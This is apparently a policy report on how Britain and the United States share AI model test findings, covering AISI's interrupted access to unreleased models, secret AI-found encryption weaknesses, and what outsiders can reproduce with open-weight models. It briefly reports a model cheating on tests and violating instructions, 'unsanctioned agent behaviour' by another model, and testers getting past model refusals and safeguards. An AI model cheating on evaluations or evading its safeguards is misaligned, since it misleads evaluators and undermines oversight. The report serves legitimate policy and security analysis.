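Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only for a set of American organisations. AISI did not get to test it first. It was the first Anthropic model to go through pre-release testing without the institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in Parliament, the prime minister, Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security but did not criticise Anthropic or Washington, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before.

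*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models. Two days later Politico revealed that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, and that a British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg the next day.

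A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The wish for a head start is reasonable, because if a new model can find flaws in the software that runs American hospitals, the government will want to repair them before more people can use the model. But AISI would mostly be looking for the same flaws, and a test by an allied government adds little risk of misuse if the model stays on the developer's computers.

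The claim about policy is harder to accept, because AISI had received the first Mythos in April and GPT-6 Astra in early September, and had tested Fable's safeguards during the same weeks as the American government. American agencies may have finished with Astra before AISI began, but British officials had evidently not expected a rule that they must always wait.

The British government objected partly on grounds of fairness and partly for a practical reason. "These risks do not stop at national borders," a Cabinet Office spokesperson said after the Mythos 5.1 report. If Heron goes on sale in Britain and America on the same day, British water companies face the danger at the same time as American ones and deserve the same warning. That warning could easily come too late, because the June executive order allows the American government up to 30 days with a model before its release. If American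 agencies used all 30 and AISI had to wait for them to finish, AISI's test would begin on launch day.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request. According to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give AISI early access without defying the administration. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, whom Burnham had by then given a seat at the cabinet table. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days from its launch.

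For an ally that wants to exchange findings, the September episode is more worrying than the June order. The June order was a blunt legal measure that happened to affect everyone. In September the White House made a request, which it can target as narrowly as it likes, and it singled out the testers of America's closest intelligence partner.

### What Britain can offer in return

Britain's best offer is probably a second team of skilled testers. If CAISI tested Heron alone, it might miss the elicitation method that raised the score from 2 water plants to 14. An American official would want to know about such a method before approving a release, but CAISI, with its much smaller budget, cannot count on finding every one itself.

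AISI's offer of a second opinion has limits, because developers have their own testers and can hire private ones, such as METR or Irregular. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. That gives AISI an advantage over private testers, but the American government has the same kind of knowledge. A second opinion is also useful only if it arrives in time, so each time the United States delays AISI's access, AISI's work becomes less valuable to the United States.

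Inspect, AISI's testing software, gives Britain less leverage than it appears to, because American testers could keep using the public version even if the United States stopped lending Britain models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could also act as an honest broker, since it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. That role may appeal more to Japan or Kenya than to an American administration that wants to examine American products first.

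Intelligence is worth more, because Britain can tell the United States how criminals and hostile states are using AI against British targets, which no test of Heron can show. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. American officials would want to know which models the attackers had used and how. But Britain would be unwise to make this intelligence conditional on access to models. It receives a great deal from the Americans in return, and it could lose far more in a quarrel that spread to terrorism or Russia than it would gain from a few weeks with Mythos 5.1.

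In the 1940s Britain had uranium ore that the American bomb programme needed, and it got some information in exchange. Britain has nothing as scarce to offer in AI. According to RUSI's analysis, a group that includes BAE Systems and Babcock, two large British defence companies, announced plans in June for a "fully sovereign" British model. AISI could test such a model without American permission, but Washington would have little reason to want the results unless the model was nearly as capable as the American ones.

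On balance, Britain offers enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the United States, but it lacks the leverage to insist on it. The two episodes fit this reading. British lobbying reportedly failed in June, when access returned only after Commerce lifted the order for everyone. It seems to have worked in October, when the White House had little to lose by giving way.

### Access that Washington can switch off

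Under the amended nuclear treaty, a government that wants to end the exchange of information must give a year's notice. Anthropic got no notice in June, and there is no sign that AISI got any in September. AISI does much of its useful work on an unreleased model within a few weeks, so a 17-day interruption can take up much of that time. If Heron's developer had planned to lend it to AISI from 24 September until a launch on 11 October, AISI would have missed the whole test.

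Uncertain access may also affect what AISI is willing to say, because a tester that needs permission to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. There is no evidence that AISI has done this, and in 2026 it published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. But other governments have to judge its reports from outside. If AISI told Canada that Heron's safeguards were adequate a week after Washington had restored AISI's access, a Canadian official might wonder whether the testers had felt free to say anything else. CAISI would lose too, because AISI's findings would be of little use as a second opinion if AISI were afraid to disagree.

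The problem will grow if dangerous abilities appear earlier in a model's development. In a letter of 29 November, the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) advised Andy Burnham on the state of the technology, and he read two passages to a committee of MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In them, AISI wrote that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. Neither passage mentions access, but if AISI is right, borrowing a finished model shortly before release may be too late, because the developer may already have used it for months to build its successor.

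Burnham proposed that independent experts check how developers manage these risks, perhaps from inside the companies. British experts would need even more American consent to do this in American laboratories than AISI needs now. A British tester at Anthropic's San Francisco offices would be a foreign national inside the United States, so the June order would have shut them out along with Anthropic's own foreign staff.

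The United States could make access more dependable without giving up its head start. It could promise that AISI may begin testing a fixed number of days after American agencies do, even if those agencies have not finished, and that AISI may complete any test it has started. Commerce could also exempt named allied institutes from future export orders in advance. Its letter of 26 June, which exempted selected partners and their foreign employees, offers a precedent. A later president could still withdraw these promises, but would have to do so openly and explain the decision to an ally, which is harder than making a quiet request to two companies.

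## The undisclosed encryption weaknesses that the US shared with Britain

In December 2026, British officials confirmed that the United States had secretly told them about a discovery from tests of unreleased AI models. The discovery concerns weaknesses in encryption that people use every day. This is the clearest public example so far of one ally confidentially sharing a dangerous AI test result with another.

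Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to solve. A faster way of solving one of them weakens every product that relies on that problem. Cryptographers have long expected large quantum computers, which nobody has built yet, to solve some of these problems. Governments therefore want organisations to switch to "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on different problems. NIST has been issuing standards for it since 2024.

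### Four days in December

On 2 December the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. It said that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, and told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a second statement that day, the NSA, the US cyber security agency and the White House's cyber office said they had assessed, in consultation with the companies, that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Neither statement identified a company or an algorithm. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reported that eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade.

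Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a notice the same day urging British organisations to follow its existing timetable. On Thursday its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, gave journalists the first official confirmation from outside the United States. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he told them, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

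According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported on Thursday that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the weaknesses, and the companies confirmed this on Saturday. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly reported them to the US government.

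Anthropic had also published cryptography papers on Monday 30 November, which caused some confusion. They describe a theoretical attack, requiring a large quantum computer, on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The companies said the papers were unrelated to the secret discovery, and Whitehouse said that the two were "not in the same ballpark".

### What the public knows

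| Question | Public answer by 6 December |
|---|---|
| Is there a discovery, and is it sound? | Yes, according to the NCSC |
| Does it affect encryption now in use? | Yes, some of it |
| Who found it? | OpenAI and Anthropic; the US agencies did not say |
| Where is the fault? | In the underlying mathematics, so it has always existed |
| Which algorithms does it affect? | Withheld |
| Does it weaken them or break them completely? | Withheld |
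| How does the attack work, and how did the companies find it? | Withheld |
| When did they find it? | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| What should organisations do? | List the encryption they use and move to the post-quantum standards |

As far as anyone can tell, the information most useful to an attacker remains secret, but the Financial Times identified the companies within a day of the NSA's warning. Word of a discovery may have leaked even earlier. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions that in the days before the warning, the media speculated that AI had found weaknesses in common algorithms. Some of that may have been guesswork, since AI had been solving hard mathematical problems all autumn.

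### Who decided what to publish

The companies say they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, but they do not mention consulting any other government. When journalists asked Whitehouse who had made the discovery and why its details were not public, he said those questions were "for NSA". An official following the third-party rule would answer this way, because the rule leaves the release of shared intelligence to the country that supplied it.

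Whitehouse did clarify one point. On Wednesday the Americans had left reporters unsure whether the warning referred to Anthropic's published papers, and on Thursday he told them it did not. Either the NSA had cleared him to say so or British officials thought the point harmless. Britain could explain the warning a little better than the Americans had, but it could not, or would not, publish the secret.

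He did not identify the classified channel. It was probably the signals intelligence exchange, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. Specialists on both sides have the clearances and training to discuss a weakness in encryption. A finding about a dangerous virus would have no such well-used route. Nothing public indicates that AISI, its American counterpart or their 2024 memorandum played any part.

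It is also unclear what Britain received. GCHQ's mathematicians may have studied the attack and confirmed it themselves, or Whitehouse may have been relaying the NSA's judgement that it was valid. In the published accounts, he also did not say when the Americans told Britain. The NCSC published its notice on the same day as the American warning, which would fit an earlier briefing, but officials could have written a short notice of support within hours.

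At least one other company, Cloudflare, has said it was briefed. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that it could not yet give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks with other early reactions. There is good reason to brief a company like Cloudflare, because it handles traffic for many websites and can upgrade them at once. Nobody has said whether the US also briefed the other companies that backed its call, or the governments of Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Japan.

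### A discovery by a model is not a measurement of one

Unlike an ordinary evaluation finding, which describes a model, the secret the US shared with Britain is about encryption. For the invented model Heron, AISI would want to know how often it succeeds, with what tools and with how much human help. The companies have published none of this about their own models, and the NCSC may not have received it either. British officials could know precisely how the attack works but have little idea which future models could find another.

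The discovery most resembles Heron's attack code, because anyone with a full description and enough computing power could use it. This makes a leak especially dangerous but also makes the discovery easier for an ally to check. A British mathematician could work through the argument on paper, or perhaps try the attack on a deliberately short key. Britain could still have checked the discovery even if Washington had cut off its access to the models, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

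The companies' and the government's interests also seem to have coincided. Both companies restricted access to the discovery and tightened security around their most capable models. Only the companies and their chosen testers had access to these models, so no ordinary customer could have used them to repeat the discovery. The case therefore cannot show whether a government could keep a finding secret if the developer wanted to publish it, or if the developer's customers were already using the model.

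That protection will weaken when similar models go on sale. The companies say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on common encryption. A method for bypassing those safeguards would then also be a valuable secret.

### Two discoverers, and perhaps more

The two companies say they found weaknesses separately, but it is less certain that they found the same ones. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, writes that both "independently discovered the flaws", which suggests the flaws were the same. The companies' own wording could also describe two different flaws. The officials' wording does not settle the matter, since Whitehouse spoke of a single discovery and the NSA of several.

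If both companies found the same weakness, one repeated the other's discovery within months, apparently without a leak. A third team with a comparable model could then probably find it too. It would not need a copy of either company's model, because the algorithms that protect the internet are public. If the weaknesses were different, the case is hardly more reassuring. Two teams would have searched the same field at about the same time and each found a weakness, so there may well be more.

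The two successes at OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence about other developers, because both companies have some of the world's strongest models, recruit similar people and train their models on much of the same published mathematics. Their success is better evidence of what another leading developer could do than of what a foreign laboratory with weaker models could do. But the companies expect competition, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". They were partly defending their own work, since some people want to restrict AI companies' research on cryptography. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading academic cryptographer whom they cite, has likewise argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

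Someone else might already have found the same weaknesses and kept quiet. GCHQ itself kept a major discovery secret after its mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography, the basis of secure communication between strangers online, in the early 1970s. American academics published the idea in 1976, and GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997. A hostile intelligence agency that found a way to read other countries' messages would have even less reason to announce it.

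No third discoverer had come forward by 6 December, but that means very little after only four days. The exact dates of the two discoveries would be better evidence, because the gap between them would show how quickly one leading company could follow another. The companies may have good reasons for withholding the dates, since an attacker could use them to estimate how hard the search was, but without them nobody outside can judge whether the government warned the public promptly.

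### What a warning gives away

Attackers also learned from the public warning that there was something worth looking for. The NSA's decision to speak at all strengthened that message. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

The public reassurances that followed also gave information away. Officials and companies said that the post-quantum standards were safe, that the fault was in the mathematics and not in someone's software, and that Anthropic's published papers were unrelated. Whitehouse added that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which suggests that an attack would take unusual skill or resources. Each remark was reasonable, but a hostile researcher can learn from them together where not to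 look and roughly how hard the work may be.

Detailed advice is riskier still. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods and suggested larger versions of some established ones as a stopgap. Within a day, an independent cryptographer had used this guidance to infer which algorithms the discovery affected. His inference may be wrong, because the government had not approved any of the listed methods for national security systems, and the NSA might have told operators to remove them anyway. Readers could not tell which instructions came from the discovery and which were routine.

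Deadlines can reveal a secret in the same way. If a government suddenly moved a deadline from 2030 to next spring, people would infer that it expected trouble soon. Britain avoided this by keeping its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030, although Whitehouse insisted that the timetable was not optional. An executive order in June set the American deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. The NSA could also point to a deadline that was already close. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a set of requirements for national security systems takes effect on 1 January.

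OpenAI and Anthropic were more open about their own plans: they had expected to upgrade their systems several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Since they know what the weakness is, an outsider might take their schedule more seriously than the official one. But their schedule is ambiguous evidence. AI companies are attractive targets for spies and can probably replace their software faster than a hospital can, and a company that has just helped to alarm the public would look foolish if it upgraded slowly. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had also moved its recommended deadline forward to 2029 in March, so a company can have other reasons to hurry.

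Vague warnings also cause problems. Reuters could not reconcile the NSA's "significant threat" with the joint statement's assurance that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. Both can be true if the attack is serious but difficult, though the agencies did not explain this. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Johnson describes how the lack of information led to dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Hours after the warning, the owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive for nearly 17 years moved their coins to more secure addresses. They may have had other reasons, but people relying on old encryption had an understandable reason to act without waiting for details.

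A bank that uses several kinds of encryption but doesn't know which algorithm is weak has to decide what to replace first by following general priorities, such as starting with devices whose encryption is hard to change after purchase. It may spend months replacing safe encryption while the weak algorithm stays in use elsewhere.

Waiting is also risky because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Nobody has confirmed that the weakness lets someone read stored messages. If it does, upgrading will protect new messages but not the copies that spies already hold. The method would then have to stay secret as long as the old messages mattered, perhaps long after everyone had upgraded.

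The encryption warning could be useful without the details because a general remedy already existed. An organisation can replace the vulnerable mathematics by adopting the post-quantum standards, even if it does not know what the weakness is. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically would get the improvement without doing anything.

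Officials would find it harder to warn people about Heron in this way. The manufacturer of the water controllers would have to repair one particular flaw, and attackers routinely compare old and new versions of a program to see what a repair changed. Releasing the repair could therefore reveal much of the original finding, even if an ally had kept it secret. The governments would need to agree on when the manufacturer releases the repair, so that waterworks in every member country can install it before attackers work out what it fixes.

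## What non-members can find by testing the same models

An open-weight model can now turn a software security fix into an attack on computers that don't have the fix yet. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* with GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox security fixes before it ships them to users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to break into all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on their computer.

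Anthropic had already found the same kind of danger with Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview wrote working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The two success rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted individual patches while Ament and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI needed only one way into each version. Anthropic had published its result, so Epoch knew the experiment was worth trying. But Epoch didn't need Mythos Preview or its attack code, so even if governments had kept both secret, an outsider could have demonstrated the danger with a model that anyone can download.

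### What an outsider needs

An outsider who wants to repeat a test of Heron, the invented model that attacks water plants, needs access to Heron or a model about as capable, and people who are good at elicitation. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the company's progress in finding browser flaws partly to stronger models and partly to its own better techniques for steering them and filtering out false alarms. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) makes a similar point about other early users. A team can practise these skills on any capable model, so others can probably make up the head start that AISI gets from its method for raising Heron's score from 2 plants to 14.

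Testers also have to notice when a model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed multistage attacks, and separate tests in which it violated its instructions. A careless outsider could mistake cheating for skill and report a danger that does not exist.

Testing costs most at the start. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including experiments to build a realistic offline copy of the target. Once the copy was ready, each successful attack cost about $1,000, and the fastest took 12 hours. A larger budget can also reveal abilities that a smaller one misses. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from about 3 hours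 of human work to 10.5. Costs on this scale are small for a government and affordable for many companies and universities.

How much testers need subject experts depends on the field. In a cyber test, a computer can usually confirm the result, because the attack either opens the target file or fails. A biologist has to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus make sense, and may need a laboratory to be sure. For some nuclear questions, only people with access to classified data can check the answer.

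### What each level of access reveals

Outsiders cannot test Heron before its release, and even the chosen testers may see different versions of it. After reporting on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Without access to Heron, outsiders could still test its predecessor or search the water controllers for flaws.

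Some developers let selected partners use a model before the public can, or instead of the public. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI offers trusted defenders a specialised security model (*GPT‑6 Cyber*, November). If Heron's developer ran such a scheme, a partner company could discover most of what AISI knows, although its contract might forbid it to publish.

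Once Heron is a public service, any customer can test it, but the developer can block requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer loses these controls if it releases Heron's weights. Users can then remove the model's safeguards, train it further and run it unmonitored.

The table shows what a competent outsider could work out at each level without receiving a leak.

| Part of the finding | Unreleased | Limited partners | Public service | Open weights |
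|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that Heron can take over water plants | Only by inference from a similar model | Yes, for the partners | Yes, unless the safeguards block the test | Yes |
| The score | No | Approximately | Approximately, and often too low | Approximately |
| AISI's test questions | No, but outsiders can write similar ones | No, but partners can write similar ones | No, but customers can write similar ones | No, but users can write similar ones |
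| The elicitation method | Partly, by practising on other models | Yes, or something equivalent | Much of it | Yes, and users can also retrain Heron |
| The harmful output | Perhaps, by hand or with another model | Yes, if the partners' version allows it | Yes, if the user gets past the safeguards | Yes |
| The safeguard bypass | Perhaps, if an attack on an older model still works | Yes, if the partners' version has the same safeguards | Yes, with enough skill and attempts | Yes, but users can simply remove the safeguards |

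If AISI had used a public test, outsiders could repeat it exactly and check the score. One such test is ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

Keeping a safeguard bypass for an open-weight model secret would be almost pointless. NIST (2026) notes that users who run such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts.

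### Who tests models outside the Five Eyes

In China, developers and independent groups both publish test results. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's hacking scores in August while delaying release of the model's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai said the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test that uses known software vulnerabilities, which was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A government might have withheld that result until the company had finished its safety work, because attackers could learn from it which model to wait for.

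Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, also tests other developers' models, including American ones. Its first monitoring report covered 15 developers and found that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for safeguards, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced another round of results in May 2026. Such a ranking helps buyers and regulators, but it also shows attackers which models are least likely to refuse.

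In the best European example, the French non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Dual-use biology is research that could serve either medicine or weapons. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to test models but does not appear to have published anything comparable.

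Government institutes outside the Five Eyes have been more discreet. The joint exercise that Singapore's institute helped lead withheld the models' names, the detail an attacker would most want. No institute in this group seems to have independently published a dangerous finding about a named model. The institutes in Japan, France and South Korea may be withholding such findings.

The Firefox experiment is the clearest case from an independent group. Epoch's researchers told Mozilla about an unpublished flaw that the most recent attacks relied on. Mozilla repaired it on 27 October, and the researchers published three days later. A government would probably have followed much the same order, although it might have withheld the fact that a free model could do the work for $1,000.

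### How far open-weight models trail the closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that scores about the same as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for cyber abilities, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

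The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that normally require ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

The upper figure comes from longer tests in simulated networks. One, called "The Last Ones", requires a model to complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also did not tune its methods for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

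Epoch AI's estimate is for a later model, GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this result to 16 October. The cyber gap is longer than the four-month gap Epoch found in May for AI abilities in general.

Epoch measured cyber ability with an index that places models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how Epoch built the index in June from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Its researchers took scores from public leaderboards and developers' reports, and read some off AISI's published charts. Epoch's and AISI's estimates therefore share some evidence, which makes their agreement slightly weaker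 confirmation than it appears. Lyptus Research got a similar figure, 5.7 months, from its own study of 291 tasks.

AISI and Epoch tested different models in different ways, so these figures do not show that the gap widened between July and October. AISI also warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The October figure may already be too high. Ament and colleagues wrote at the end of October that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Chinese model, were due to be released in early November, and that early test scores suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at cyber work.

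Individual scores can be misleading too. GLM-5.3's result on CyberGym suggests it had overtaken the American models, but Epoch had warned in June that leading models were already close to the benchmark's maximum score. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which leaves more room for improvement.

### What a similar model gives away

If Heron can take over a common brand of water plant controller, that finding is partly about the controller, which is weak whichever model attacks it. A researcher who shows the same weakness with GLM-5.3 has learned what water companies and attackers most need to know, without learning Heron's score or how to bypass its safeguards.

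The other model does not have to be as good as Heron. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". In July, the British and American institutes ran the same test on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. That success showed that a model the public would soon be able to download could complete the attack, about three months after the first closed model had. Outsiders may therefore learn of a danger well before an open-weight model matches the closed one's average score.

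The same argument fails if the other model is much weaker. After Anthropic described several flaws that Mythos Preview had found, the security company AISLE said that small open models could recognise some of them too. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that the small models succeeded on a fairly simple flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and mostly failed on a subtler one in OpenBSD, even after the researchers pointed them to the right piece of code. An outsider who did not know where to look would have found the task harder.

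Outsiders can also rediscover a flaw more easily than they can reproduce an exploit for it. Epoch argues that models before Mythos Preview were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved much more clearly at exploiting them. Outsiders might therefore find the flaw in the water controllers some time before they could write Heron's attack code.

In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued prematurely that open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. A month later, Kimi K3 could not gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. By the end of September, however, Fasano and colleagues had reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger, but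 Epoch's Firefox experiment supports the claim.

Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying to break into Chrome with GLM-5.3, and failed. If AISI knew that Heron could do it, outsiders could not have confirmed this with the same open-weight model. They might suspect it, since browsers have much in common, but they would not know whether to spend another $100,000.

### Findings that may stay out of reach

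Some findings are harder for outsiders to reproduce than the open-weight gap suggests, partly because a provider can refuse dangerous requests. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, but the same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a more determined attacker might do better. Even so, a researcher with an ordinary subscription to Heron could easily spend weeks getting nothing but refusals.

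Heron's refusals do not protect a finding once another model can produce it. No company that gave Ament and colleagues access to GLM-5.3, including Z.ai itself, blocked their work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but otherwise it looked just like a real attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's requests, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

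The American order against Fable 5 in June may have been based on a finding that outsiders could reproduce. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that older Claude models and Chinese open-weight models could already do what the Amazon report behind the order described. The method for bypassing Fable's own safeguards may still have been worth protecting, although the underlying cyber abilities were much less secret.

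Government testers can also test versions of a model that customers can't. The British and American institutes compared closed American models with Kimi K3 after switching off the American models' safeguards. AISI also switched off safeguards when it tested models on its hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A customer who ran a similar test on the public version might get a low score and not know whether the model lacked the ability or was refusing to use it.

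This advantage is probably temporary. A trusted partner may get a less restricted version, and an open-weight model may later show the same ability with no safeguards to remove. Companies can also combine the models they have. Japan's Sakana AI says its Fugu Ultra, which switches between publicly available models, can match Mythos, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Sakana is describing its own product, but a country without access to Mythos could try the same approach.

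Classified knowledge is a more durable barrier. If Heron produced a plausible design for a nuclear weapon, a university team could read it but could not tell whether it would work. American and British weapon scientists could compare it with secret data. Their counterparts in Russia, China or France could do the same, so the barrier would not keep the finding from every rival. It would work better against a terrorist group, which could not check the design either and would also need the nuclear material.

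Biology falls somewhere in between. Much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers, but CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that AI cannot yet replace the biological materials and physical experiments needed to make a pathogen. AISI's gap covers only cyber abilities, but SaferAI's tests put GLM-5.2 just a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well. Still, a model's willingness to answer, or even a good score on written questions, does not prove that its instructions would work in a laboratory. If government scientists found in secure tests that Heron's instructions worked, an outsider could get the same text from a similar model without knowing that the instructions worked.

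## How long a shared finding can stay secret

Outsiders can eventually learn much of what AISI knows about Heron, the hypothetical model that attacks water plants, and an alliance needs to know how soon. If findings usually stay secret for two years, water companies can repair their controllers well before attackers catch up, but if they stay secret for only two weeks, an ally's officials may still be arranging clearances when they get out. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI evaluation findings. The best available estimate combines a simple formula with records of how often different people have found the same software flaws, codebreaking methods and weapon designs.

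### A formula for the life of a secret

A shared finding gets out when a member leaks it or an outsider rediscovers it. If both happen at steady rates, the chance that the finding survives as a secret for t years is:

S(t) = exp(−(a·m + r·N)·t)

- S(t) is the chance that no outsider has the finding after t years.
- t is the time in years since the first discovery.
- m is the number of members that hold the finding.
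- a is the rate at which each member leaks, per year.
- N is the number of outsiders with enough access and skill to look for it.
- r is the rate at which each of those outsiders rediscovers it, per year.
- exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.

On any one day, the chance of losing the secret is about (a·m + r·N) divided by 365. The chance of keeping it over a longer period is the product of the daily chances of keeping it, so that chance falls exponentially over time, as in radioactive decay.

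Suppose five members share the finding and each leaks at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once in fifty years on average. Twenty outsiders have a model good enough to repeat the test, and each would need ten years on average to succeed, so r is 0.1. Each party's rate is low, but together the members add 0.1 a year to the total rate and the outsiders add 2.0. The finding has a 35% chance of staying secret for six months, and the median time before it gets out is about four months.

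| Members | Outsiders with access | Chance of lasting six months | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 35% | 4 months |
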